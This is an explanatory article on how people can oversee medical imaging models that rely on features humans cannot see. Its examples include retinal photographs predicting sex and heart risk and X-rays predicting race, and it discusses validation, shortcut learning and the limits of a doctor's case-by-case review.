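# Overseeing models that rely on predictive features humans cannot perceive

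## What it means for a model to use features people cannot see

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that predicts whether a patient's blood sugar is badly controlled from a photograph of the front of the eye. Doctors do not learn to make that prediction from such photographs, so an eye specialist looking at the same photograph cannot readily tell whether the network is right.

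An imperceptible feature is something in the input that helps a model predict and that trained people do not see, or do not know to look for. Many of the best documented cases come from medical imaging, because researchers can compare a prediction with a later blood test, biopsy or death record. Such features create a difficulty for the overseer, meaning anyone responsible for checking a model, such as a doctor, a developer, a regulator, or a person supervising an AI system.

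### How training selects features

An image classifier starts as a large formula whose adjustable numbers don't yet have useful values. Developers collect images and label each one, for instance as "blood sugar high" or "not high". In this example, the label comes from a laboratory test, which serves as the ground truth against which they score predictions. The classifier computes a score from the grid of brightness values that makes up an image. An optimisation procedure compares the score with the label and shifts the adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the scores closely match the labels, and the developers test the classifier on images it was not trained on.

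Training a classifier does not take into account what people can see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the label y is written as +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that high values tend to go with one label and low values with the other. In the paper's simplified model, a classifier computes a weighted sum of its features, and training sets the weights so that the sum agrees with the labels as often as possible, which means that only a feature's usefulness matters. An animal's ears are useful, and so may be a faint regularity in the pixels that no person would notice. Ilyas and colleagues also built sets of pictures in which only such faint regularities matched the labels, and classifiers trained on them still did well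 on ordinary photographs.

For some years, models came to rely more on the cues that people use as they became more accurate, but that trend has since reversed. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, asked participants to mark the parts of everyday photographs that identify an object, then compared the marks with the parts that most affected each model's output. The best-matching network captured about half of the variation in the human marks. The match fell steeply in more accurate networks, whose decisions depended more on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. The researchers could bring a network back towards human cues by training it to match the human marks as well as the labels, so developers can avoid this drift, but only if they deliberately try to.

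### Scoring a model by hand

Suppose a model scores ten patients, four with a disease and six without. The healthy patients score 0.70, 0.52, 0.40, 0.28, 0.15 and 0.08.

| Patient with the disease | Score | Healthy patients with a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 6 |
| B | 0.81 | 6 |
| C | 0.64 | 5 |
| D | 0.35 | 3 |

Pairing every sick patient with every healthy one gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The sick patient has the higher score in 20 of them. The AUC is that share, 20/24, or about 0.83. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.0.

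A clinic needs a cut-off to act on the scores. At 0.60, the model flags A, B, C and one healthy patient. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 3/4 or 75%. Its specificity, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, is 5/6 or 83%. If the clinic lowers the cut-off to 0.30, the model catches all four sick patients but also flags three of the six healthy ones. The AUC is 0.83 at both cut-offs, since the order of the patients has not changed. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, hold that no AUC is high enough by itself to make a model "useful", because it does not account for the harm of a missed tumour or a needless operation.

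A model's measured accuracy can also depend on where the test patients come from. Internal validation uses people from the same population as the training data. External validation uses data from places, machines or people not included in training. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports that accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from a separate eye centre.

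### Good scores for bad reasons

Lang and colleagues also studied a classifier that predicted low levels of haemoglobin, the blood's oxygen carrier, from photographs of the eye. To find out what it relied on, they trained an image generator to strengthen or weaken one visual attribute at a time and recorded how the classifier's score changed. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin. It also raised the predicted chance that the patient was female, and low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age. Sex is therefore the likely confounder, a third factor linked both to the image, through make-up, and to the outcome.

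Eyeliner would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but has no stable link to what the developers want the model to detect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a better known example, a classifier that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from cues such as a metal token on the scan, and its predictions relied largely on each hospital's pneumonia rate. An ordinary test on held-out images from the same hospitals could not expose the problem, because those images carry the same tokens. Public image collections can create the same problem. In the brain MRI collection used in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026),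 almost all the images without a tumour come from a single source, so a model could use any trace of that source's scanner to predict that there is no tumour.

People can see some shortcuts. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) gives the chest drain as a typical shortcut for collapsed lung, and any radiologist can spot one. A feature that people cannot see may be a shortcut too, but it may also be a real sign of disease that medicine has yet to describe. Oversight is difficult when the overseer can neither see the feature nor tell whether it is a shortcut or a real sign.

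Developers often use saliency maps, which are heat maps marking the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. Lang and colleagues point out that these maps show where the model found a cue but seldom what the cue was. For example, a bright patch over the eyelid doesn't show whether the model used the lid's colour, its thickness or the make-up on it.

### Why people miss a feature

The Digital Pathology Association's white paper, *Computational pathology definitions, best practices, and recommendations for regulatory guidance*, distinguishes features beyond human vision from features that nobody had yet discovered. Cues that a person could see individually but could not combine belong in a third group.

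Limits of vision are easiest to measure in CT. According to *Pixel-Level Deep Segmentation*, a CT image holds 4,096 grey levels per pixel, while diagnostic displays show at most 256 and people can distinguish perhaps 700 to 900. *Seeing or believing in hyperplexed spatial proteomics via antibodies* gives two conflicting estimates of the human figure, about 870 and about 30. Software can work on the full range, but radiologists choose a band of the scanner's density scale and stretch it over the greys they have. At a standard body setting the band is 300 units wide, so a difference of 3 units appears as roughly two and a half shades. Zhou and Tian (2025), in *Human visual perception‐based grayscale contrast enhancement with adaptive window settings*, put the smallest difference an eye can notice at about three shades, and only against mid-grey. They had four CT physicists look for a rod 10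 mm wide with this 3-unit contrast, present in half of 720 test images. At the standard setting, the physicists' consensus reading caught 21% of the rods, although individual physicists ranged from 33% to 86%. When an algorithm chose the setting for each image, the consensus caught 70% from the same scan data.

Better displays may help less when a pattern is spread over the whole image and no single spot looks odd. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) suggests that people fail to recognise features that neural networks depend on partly because the features are spread out in this way, and partly because human vision is not sharp enough.

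People can see other patterns but have not learned that they matter. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) used microscope slides from 3,652 patients in Graz to develop a model that predicts death from bowel cancer. Its AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 and 0.69 in two further sets of patients from the same institute. The researchers had not specified which tissue patterns the model should use. To find out which ones it used, they had software sort patches of the slides into 200 groups by appearance. The group most strongly tied to high risk showed small clumps of tumour cells next to fat, and people who had studied examples could identify this pattern with 87.0% to 95.5% accuracy.

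Pathologists had independently described a very similar pattern by eye, but their definition requires tumour cells to touch the fat directly. In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) checked 175 patches showing the model's pattern and found direct contact in 66.9% of them, and in none of 125 comparison patches. In tumours without direct contact, the model's pattern was not associated with worse survival. This is some evidence that the model had found an imprecise proxy for the feature that matters, and that the pathologists' definition was needed to make it more precise.

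The bowel cancer model also shows how a model can combine many weak cues. Tumour grade, stage and other information already on a patient's record accounted for only 18% of the variation in its scores. Ten of the new tissue patterns accounted for 57% to 61%, and all 200 together for 73% to 80%. A pathologist could learn many of these patterns, but she could not estimate how much of each of the 200 was on a slide and weigh the results against each other. She might not need to do this to predict outcomes nearly as well as the model, since a computer's count of the tumour-and-fat pattern alone reached AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68, not far below the whole model. Accounting for a particular patient's score would still require many patterns.

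These distinctions are not always clear in practice. In some cases, Lang and colleagues' animations made a change in the image easy to see, but the experts still could not describe it clearly or explain it.

### Where case-by-case review fails

Hospitals commonly rely on a doctor to check the software's output one patient at a time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what radiologists need to do this for head CT scans: expertise in the scans, an ability to recognise the software's failures, and authority to override it. Suppose the software reports bleeding in the brain, and the radiologist checks the scan for blood. Say she finds it in 90% of flagged patients who have a bleed and mistakenly thinks she sees it in 5% of those who do not. Her reading is useful whether or not she agrees with the software. If she sees blood, the odds that the software is right rise 18-fold (90 ÷ 5), and if she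 does not, they fall to about a tenth of what they were (10 ÷ 95).

Suppose software predicts a disease from a feature that people cannot see, and a radiologist who checks the scan thinks it looks normal. She learns nothing about whether the prediction is right, because she cannot see the feature and the scan would look just as normal to her either way. If she calls 95% of scans normal both when the prediction is right and when it is wrong, her disagreement multiplies the odds that it is right by 95 ÷ 95, or one, which leaves them unchanged. If the feature were partly visible, her disagreement would change the odds a little.

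Her agreement is hardly a better check on the model. She may have noticed some unrelated oddity, which leaves the basis for the model's prediction unexamined. Or she may have gone along with the machine, as people tend to do even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Her authority to override the model is of little help if she has no basis for using it. If she overrides every flag she cannot confirm, she discards exactly the predictions that go beyond her own reading, and if she never overrides, her review has no effect.

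### Validate, restrict or accept

An overseer cannot judge a single prediction of high blood sugar by looking at the image, but she can have a laboratory test a thousand flagged patients and a thousand unflagged ones and count the model's errors. This requires a ground truth that does not depend on the same image reading, and test data in which likely shortcuts are no longer correlated with the label. Geirhos and colleagues show why the second requirement matters with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In training, the stars always appeared in two corners of the picture and the moons in the other two. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes moved. The experimenters could test for this shortcut because they knew what it was, whereas a tester who cannot see the feature has to vary hospitals, scanners and patient groups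 and may still miss the shortcut. Many developers have done less than that. Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues (2023) report in *AI pitfalls and what not to do* that of 151 imaging products the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by November 2021, only 34% had validation at more than one institution.

Developers can instead restrict the model to visible grounds by having it report findings that a doctor can check, or at least remove a signal they distrust. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports an experiment by Zhang on a pathology model whose internal features could be used to identify which hospital a slide came from, with an AUC of 0.948. After Zhang filtered those features, that AUC fell to 0.579, close to guessing, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. We cannot tell from these figures whether the small drop for disease came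 from losing a shortcut or losing real information about disease. Performance may fall much further when the hidden feature is the whole reason for using the model.

The remaining option is to accept the signal unexplained and limit how it is used. A flag might lead to a blood test but never directly to treatment, and only for the kinds of patients and machines on which the model has a track record. The clinic can set the cut-off according to the stakes. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for ovarian tumours with a common cut-off of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. If a false alarm leads only to a blood test, a clinic could reasonably tolerate more false alarms.

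Whether people should rely on such signals is partly a philosophical question, and Buckner presents arguments on both sides. Human eyes evolved to pick out what helped our ancestors survive, so a pragmatist has no strong reason to prefer visible features over invisible ones that predict just as reliably. On the other hand, some invisible features may be artefacts of the method, like lens flare in a photograph, which can be useful for prediction although it is not part of the scene. A science built on features that nobody can grasp might also predict well without improving its practitioners' understanding. Buckner thinks that researchers first need a theory of which features are artefacts, and that they did not have one in 2020.

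## Sex and heart risk predicted from photographs of the retina

Ophthalmologists do not learn to tell men's retinas from women's, and they were surprised that a neural network could. Sex is one of the best subjects for studying imperceptible features because researchers can check every prediction against the patient's medical record, without relying on anyone's reading of the photograph. Clinics have no need for the prediction, since the patient's sex is already on the record.

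Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google made the discovery in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017). They trained networks on photographs of the retina, which lines the back of the eye. The photographs show the blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the macula (the area that serves sharp central vision, with the fovea at its centre). The training photographs came from 48,101 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers, and 236,234 patients of EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease.

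The researchers tested the networks on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS. The AUC for sex was 0.97 in both groups. This agreement is reassuring because the UK Biobank volunteers were mostly white and free of diabetes, while the EyePACS patients were mostly Hispanic and diabetic. But both sources had also supplied training photographs, so this was internal validation.

The networks predicted other traits with varying accuracy. Their estimates of age in the UK Biobank group were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the group's mean age every time. For systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, the average error was 11.4 mmHg, compared with 14.6 for guessing the mean. The estimates levelled off above about 150 mmHg, so the networks could not distinguish high pressure from very high pressure. For body mass index, the networks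 did little better than guessing the mean.

The team also made heat maps and had three ophthalmologists mark what each one highlighted, without telling them which prediction it was for. They marked the vessels in 98% of the maps for systolic blood pressure, as a doctor would expect. They marked the optic disc in 78% of the maps for sex, the vessels in 71% and nonspecific areas in 50%, but doctors had no prior expectation to compare these results with. The maps are also indirect evidence, since the team made them with smaller, weaker networks than those that reached 0.97.

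### Repeating the result elsewhere

Google did not share the networks for independent testing, and ophthalmologists speculated about what explained the result. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, list suggestions ranging from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara. They called the mascara idea whimsical, but Lang and colleagues later found that eyeliner could affect a classifier's predictions from photographs of the outer eye. Dieck's team trained its own network on UK Biobank photographs and reached an accuracy of 82.9%.

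In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Edward Korot and colleagues had clinicians build a network without writing code, using a Google service that designs and trains models automatically. They used 173,819 photographs from 84,743 people (the abstract mistakenly gives 84,743 as the number of photographs). The network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93 on other UK Biobank participants.

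Accuracy fell from 86.5% on UK Biobank photographs to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. It was only 69.4% on the 108 Moorfields photographs that showed disease at or near the fovea, but 85.4% on the other 144, almost as high as in UK Biobank. Most of the drop was therefore in the photographs showing disease, and the change of hospital and camera seems to have mattered little. The disease may cover the feature the network uses, or change the retina in a way that misleads it. An overseer who saw only the average would not know that the model was nearly as accurate as before for one group of patients and much less accurate for another. The difference could be found only because the researchers had graded each photograph for disease.

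Korot and colleagues also tested their model on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade, and accuracy was still 77.0%. The specialists accepted only photographs sharp enough to rule out tiny bulges in the vessels, so much of the signal seems not to depend on fine detail.

For *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (2021), Betzler, Yang and colleagues trained a network in Singapore to predict sex from retinal photographs of Malay, Chinese and Indian adults. The AUC was 0.94 when they combined all of a person's photographs and 0.87 for single photographs. It was lower in people over 65 than in younger people (0.90 against 0.96), and on photographs centred on the optic disc it was lower in the Indian group than in the other two (0.88 against 0.91). On 649 photographs taken at an angle that left the disc out of the frame, the AUC was 0.69.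 This counts against the explanation that the network was detecting mascara, since make-up on the lashes would not disappear when the camera points away from the disc.

These teams trained new networks, so their results are good evidence that men's and women's retinas differ in many populations, but they do not show that Google's networks would work in London or Singapore. A hospital buying a model needs evidence about that specific model, and among these studies only the small Moorfields test provides evidence of that kind.

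### Measuring the retina by hand

Dieck's team was replying to *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), in which Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues tried to predict sex without a neural network. They photographed one eye of each of 112 healthy young adults and measured things ophthalmologists already knew how to measure: the angles and curvature of the main vessels, how oval the optic disc was, and the amounts of red, green and blue at eight places around it. A simple statistical model then predicted sex from a weighted sum of these measurements.

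The abstract gives the result as an "accuracy rate" of 77.9%, but the results section shows that this is an AUC of 0.78. The difference matters because 76 of the 112 volunteers were men, so answering "man" every time would give an accuracy of 68% but an AUC of only 0.5. Later papers from the same group also misreport the AUC of Google's networks, 0.97, as an accuracy of 97%.

The model's weights can be inspected. Men's retinas were redder around the disc, probably because the layer of vessels behind the retina shows through more clearly in men. Women's retinas were greener and bluer, and their upper artery on the side nearest the temple ran closer to the fovea. The artery's average angle from the horizontal was 64.2° in men and 57.8° in women, but angles within each sex typically varied by 11° or 12° around those averages, so a doctor who judged sex from this angle alone would often be wrong.

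The same group followed 109 Japanese schoolchildren for three years. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2023) reports AUCs for predicting sex of 0.56 at age 8.5, 0.46 at 9.5, 0.66 at 10.5 and 0.73 at 11.5. The sample is small, but the rise around puberty suggests a biological cause. The children, the school and the camera model stayed the same, so an equipment artefact would not easily explain it. At 11.5, only five of the 54 measurements differed significantly between boys and girls. The researchers argue that deep networks succeed as their own model does, by adding up many weak cues.

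If so, better measurement should gradually close the gap with the networks, but so far the gap has closed only a little. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, used 42 measurements from 1,653 eyes, almost fifteen times as many eyes as in 2020, but the AUC was still only 0.80. They acknowledge that their measurements may not fully capture the differences between the sexes.

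Other work suggests what some of the missing information is. Men's eyes are longer on average, and *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* found that even within one sex, people with more "masculine" retinas tended to have longer eyes. Eye length cannot explain the whole difference, because *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* (2026) found thinner maculas in women even after adjusting for it. A flat photograph records thickness poorly, and networks seem to predict sex better when they have that information. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes work by Munk and colleagues in which the AUC for sex was 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans.

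### Using the networks to locate the feature

Hand measurement starts from what ophthalmologists already know, so it could miss whatever a network relies on. Dieck and colleagues tested whether their network was detecting a patchwork pattern among the light-sensing cells. Such a pattern might exist in most women because they have two X chromosomes and each cell switches one of them off at random. People with Turner syndrome are female but have a single X, so they cannot have the patchwork. The network still classified 33 of 36 of their photographs as female, so the researchers dropped the idea. An overseer could use the same approach elsewhere by guessing what the hidden feature is, finding cases that lack it, and checking whether the prediction changes.

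They then moved a grey square across each of 120 photographs and recorded how the network's score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc strongly changed the score in 80% of the photographs, and covering the centre of the macula did so in about half. The sizes and positions of the disc and fovea, which the team marked by hand on 15,000 photographs, did not separate the sexes. The researchers noticed a difference in the angles between vessels near the disc only after looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified confidently. Yamashita's group had also found a difference in vessel angles, but started from known anatomy.

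Dieck's team found no difference in colour, probably because they had evened out the colours before training. Predictions from the raw photographs overlapped little with predictions from the evened-out ones, which suggests that colour also carries information about sex. Two networks with similar accuracy may therefore depend on different features because their developers prepared the images differently.

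Ilanchezian and colleagues (2021) used a network design called BagNet, which scores small patches of the photograph separately and adds up the scores, so each patch's contribution is visible. According to Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, the optic disc supplied most of the evidence for "male" and the macula most of the evidence for "female". Even with this design, Ilanchezian's team could not say what differed in the disc or the macula between men and women.

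### Teaching people to see the difference

Dieck and colleagues tested their vessel angle in an online quiz. Participants read a tutorial, practised on 50 photographs with feedback and then classified 50 more without it. The 210 people who finished averaged 54%, and ophthalmologists did no better than the other participants. The best score was about 70%. If guessing gives 50%, the average participant beat chance by 4 points, while the network, at 82.9%, beat it by about 33.

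Delavari and colleagues made a more systematic attempt, in four steps. They first trained a network on healthy eyes only, so that it could not rely on diseases more common in one sex. They used 3,306 training photographs, compared with about 1.8 million at Google. The network's AUC was 0.66 on new photographs from a public collection and 0.73 on those from Vancouver General Hospital. A control network trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

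The researchers next made heat maps, which highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and sometimes the fovea. Another tool gradually altered a photograph to make the network score it as more strongly male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper disc, while the disc faded in the "female" versions. The researchers used both kinds of picture to form 14 measurable hypotheses, such as "the area around the disc is darker in men", rather than treating the pictures as explanations.

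They then tested all 14 on 100 photographs not used in training. Nine held up, and five of those held up again on another 400 photographs. Men's retinas had a greater total vessel length, more branches, more branching points, more vessel coverage in the upper quarter nearest the temple, and a darker ring around the disc.

The second test was worth doing because the difference between men and women in the number of branches fell from 1.07 standard deviations in the first test, a large effect, to 0.27. If the measurements follow bell curves, each of the five confirmed features would have an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.58 on its own. Two of them were barely significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.045 and 0.048 against a limit of 0.05. The 500 photographs in the two tests came from 367 people, so the analysis counted some people's left and right eyes as separate cases, which can make weak results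 look stronger. The darker ring has the best support because it fits with the stronger green and blue that Yamashita's group had measured around the disc in Japanese women.

In the final part of the study, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs looked at 100 pairs of photographs, each with one man's retina and one woman's, and tried to pick the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the non-experts 52.0%, and neither score was distinguishable from guessing. Everyone then had about 15 minutes of training, which consisted of a short illustrated presentation of the features and 50 practice pairs with feedback. On another 100 pairs without feedback, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the non-experts 66.2%.

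AUC measures how often the man's photograph would be picked correctly from a random pair, so these percentages can be compared with the networks' scores. After training, the ophthalmologists scored 15.9 points above chance. How much of the "model's advantage" they recovered depends on which model they are compared with.

| Network | AUC | Points above guessing | Share that ophthalmologists matched |
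|---|---|---|---|
| Delavari and colleagues, public collection | 0.658 | 15.8 | 101% |
| Delavari and colleagues, Vancouver | 0.728 | 22.8 | 70% |
| Poplin and colleagues | 0.97 | 47 | 34% |

The Vancouver figure is probably the fairest for Delavari's own network, because the photographs used to test the hypotheses came from the same hospital. The ophthalmologists scored 51.6% before training. If we count only their gain over that score, the share they recovered falls from 70% to 67%. Against Google's networks, the share is about a third.

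Pairs are also easier to judge than single photographs because the viewer can compare them, whereas a doctor normally sees one patient at a time, with no matching eye of the other sex for comparison. In a standard model of such choices, 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs, which is still better than the 54% in Dieck's quiz.

### What a teachable feature proves

The training results show that visible differences exist and that people can quickly learn to use them. Years of practice with retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage, before or after training. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an experiment on sorting day-old chicks by sex, a job thought to need long experience, in which novices matched professionals once someone had told them what to look for. In both cases, finding the feature seems to have been harder than learning to use it.

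It is less clear that the participants learned what the researchers meant to teach. Everyone received both the explanation and practice with feedback, and people may have noticed cues of their own in the 50 practice pairs. A group given only the practice would have shown how much the explanation added. Ophthalmologists scored 74% during practice and non-experts 80%, both higher than on the final test. Either the practice pairs were easier, or some of what people gained from feedback did not last.

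Even if participants did use the five features, the network may not. Vessel length differs between men and women, but that doesn't show that the network uses it. To show that, the researchers would have to lengthen or remove vessels in a photograph, change nothing else and see whether the score changes as predicted. They could also check whether trained people and the network misclassify the same photographs. Dieck and colleagues made a related comparison with their network and found no significant correlation between its confidence and people's confidence when classifying the photographs. This is weak evidence that the two relied on different cues, given how poorly people did in the quiz.

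The smaller network also scored 0.73, while the larger one, which was trained on 540 times as many photographs, scored 0.97. The larger network may have found features that the smaller one never did, and a person who has learned the smaller network's cues cannot use them to check the larger one. If she disagrees with the larger network about a photograph, she is probably wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Yamashita and colleagues argue that in medicine, understanding how a conclusion was reached matters as much as the conclusion, and that doctors can make only limited use of a correct result they cannot understand clinically. Korot and colleagues doubt that experts will ever fully identify the features, since no person can combine billions of small variations between pixels as a network does, and they see value in models that work without such knowledge. Delavari's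 approach offers something to both sides because it turns part of the unseen signal into quantities that software can measure and a doctor can inspect, and leaves the rest to be judged on its track record, though for sex the rest appears to be large.

### Sex differences in diabetic eye disease

The group has since used the idea to study whether diabetes damages the retinas of men and women differently. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) selected 2,967 photographs of damaged retinas and matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, severity of damage and long-term blood sugar, so that these factors would not reveal a person's sex. Two networks predicted sex with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The heat maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men.

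The researchers suggest that women may be at greater risk of swelling in the macula, and men of the advanced form of diabetic eye disease, in which abnormal new vessels grow. Confirming this would matter because doctors do not currently consider sex when they treat the disease, except in pregnancy. But the researchers stopped at forming a hypothesis and did not measure swelling or new vessels in either sex. The 2023 work produced 14 hypotheses at the same step, and nine of them later failed at least one test.

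Alternatively, the pattern may have little to do with diabetes, since Ilanchezian's network had already associated the disc with "male" and the macula with "female" in a study that was not about diabetic damage. The team also takes the AUC of 0.75 as a hint that diseased eyes contain extra signs of sex, because their earlier network had reached 0.73 on healthy eyes despite training on more photographs, but the two margins of error overlap almost completely. A direct test would be to follow men and women with diabetes and count who develops which complication.

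### Predicting heart attacks and strokes

The retina is one of the few places where doctors can see blood vessels without surgery, and heart-risk calculators typically use age, sex, smoking and blood pressure. Poplin and colleagues at Google therefore trained a network to predict major cardiac events within five years from the retinal photograph alone. Its AUC was 0.70, with an uncertainty range of 0.65 to 0.74, based on 105 people in the UK Biobank test group who had such an event.

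SCORE, a European risk calculator, reached 0.72 on the same people. It may have been at a disadvantage, because UK Biobank's cholesterol results, which the calculator normally uses, were not yet available. The most informative comparison is what happened when the researchers combined the photograph with facts that a clinic can collect in minutes:

| Information used | AUC for a cardiac event within five years |
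|---|---|
| Age alone | 0.66 |
| Photograph alone | 0.70 |
| Age, sex, blood pressure, body mass index and smoking | 0.72 |
| The same five facts plus the photograph | 0.73 |
| SCORE | 0.72 |
| SCORE plus the photograph | 0.72 |

The photograph added almost nothing to the risk prediction available from a few questions, a weight measurement and a blood pressure reading. This is probably because the network largely inferred age, sex and blood pressure from the retina and predicted risk from those. With only 105 events, the study could have missed a modest gain, so it does not rule out new information in the vessels, but it provides no good evidence of any.

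The low number of events also limits what a clinic could do with the score. Suppose the scores follow bell curves and the clinic sets the cut-off to catch half of the 105 people who had an event. It would also flag about 2,700 of the 11,730 people who did not. Only about 2% of the flagged people would have had an event, a figure known as the positive predictive value. Ordinary risk calculators have the same problem, so doctors use them to decide on further tests or preventive treatment over many years and do not treat a high score as a diagnosis.

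The case for using the photograph anyway is convenience. Poplin and colleagues cite an American heart registry in which fewer than 30% of patients had all the data for a ten-year risk score, mostly because cholesterol readings were missing. Many people with diabetes already have their retinas photographed every year or so, and the same picture could provide a risk estimate without an extra visit. But the five facts in the table don't require a blood test either, so software that asked for them would be a serious alternative.

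When the study appeared in a journal, Lily Peng, one of its authors, said in Healio's *CV risk factors visible in retinal images* (2018) that she hoped retinal photographs could give additional information about heart risk, but that "a lot of scientific work remains". Even with high accuracy at predicting age or sex, the model would still have to be tested in a trial that compares patients whose doctors receive the retinal score with patients whose doctors have only the usual risk factors, and counts heart attacks and strokes in each group.

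Newer models make the comparison with known risk factors more important. Optometry Times describes a shift in 2024 and 2025 towards large general-purpose models such as RETFound, which developers train on huge numbers of unlabelled retinal photographs and then adapt to particular diseases. Such a model could learn to detect age and sex before developers give it any labels about the heart. Once adapted to heart disease, it may reach a respectable AUC from age and sex alone. Removing those signals would be difficult, since they seem to be spread across the disc, the vessels, the macula and the colour of the retina, and it would also discard real information about risk. It is more practical to require the retinal model to predict better than a simple calculator that uses the known risk factors, in hospitals and patient groups that were not used in training. An overseer can check this without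 knowing what the model detects in the photograph.

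## Race and insurance type predicted from X-rays

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that neural networks can accurately predict a patient's race from several kinds of scan. Radiologists commonly believe that nobody can tell race from an X-ray, and that it therefore plays no part in reading one. Clinics don't need the prediction, just as they don't need a retinal photograph to learn a patient's sex. But a diagnostic network that can detect race might make more errors for some groups than for others, and earlier research had already found unequal errors.

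The researchers used patients' self-reported race as the ground truth. They treat race as a social category and note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. Their main evidence comes from three collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. They trained networks on each collection to classify patients as Asian, Black or White, then tested them on other patients from the same collection and on the other two collections. They also trained networks to distinguish Black from White patients on smaller sets of other scans.

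| Type of scan | Patients in the training collection | AUC in the same collection | AUC in other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 53,073 to 90,518 | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 997 | 0.92 | – |
| Hand X-ray | 691 | 0.87 or 0.91 (the paper gives both) | – |
| Mammogram | 27,160 | 0.81 | – |

The external validation on chest X-rays is the strongest result. The networks did almost as well on images from hospitals outside their training data, so they cannot have relied mainly on features specific to one hospital, such as the metal tokens the pneumonia classifier used.

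### Explanations that failed

Gichoya and colleagues next considered whether the networks were detecting something that differs on average between racial groups, such as body build or disease. They tried to predict race from each suspected factor without the image, and for some factors they also tested the image networks on patients who were similar in that respect.

Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, while the image networks scored 0.92 to 0.99 within groups of patients with similar body mass index. For mammograms, breast density alone gave 0.54. (The abstract gives 0.61, which is for density and age combined.) Recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61, while the networks scored at least 0.91 on X-rays with no reported disease. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Bone density was another possible explanation,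 but clipping the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone appears, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95.

These tests rule out the factors only as hospitals record them. Body mass index, for example, is calculated from height and weight, but an X-ray also shows where a person carries fat and muscle. A network could add up many such details, and the researchers accept that a combination of features may be partly responsible. In one control, a network trained on X-rays with equal disease distribution had an AUC of only 0.75. Disease patterns may therefore contribute something, or the AUC may be lower because balancing left fewer images for training.

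### Blurring, shrinking and cropping the images

The team then degraded the images to find out which parts of them carried information about race. A low-pass filter keeps gradual changes in brightness and removes fine detail, so the X-ray looks blurred. A high-pass filter keeps edges and fine texture and removes the broad shapes. Networks trained on low-pass images predicted race well until the blurring was severe. Networks trained on high-pass images did well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

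Shrinking the images to 160 × 160 pixels had little effect, and the AUC stayed above 0.95. At 4 × 4 pixels, the prediction was still better than chance. Adding random noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80.

For the cropping tests, the researchers divided each X-ray into a 3 × 3 grid. Removing any one of the nine squares made little difference, and in most cases a single square was almost as good for prediction as the whole image. The area outside the lungs was more informative than the lungs, but neither matched the full X-ray. When the researchers covered the regions that saliency maps had highlighted, the AUC fell but was still at least 0.67.

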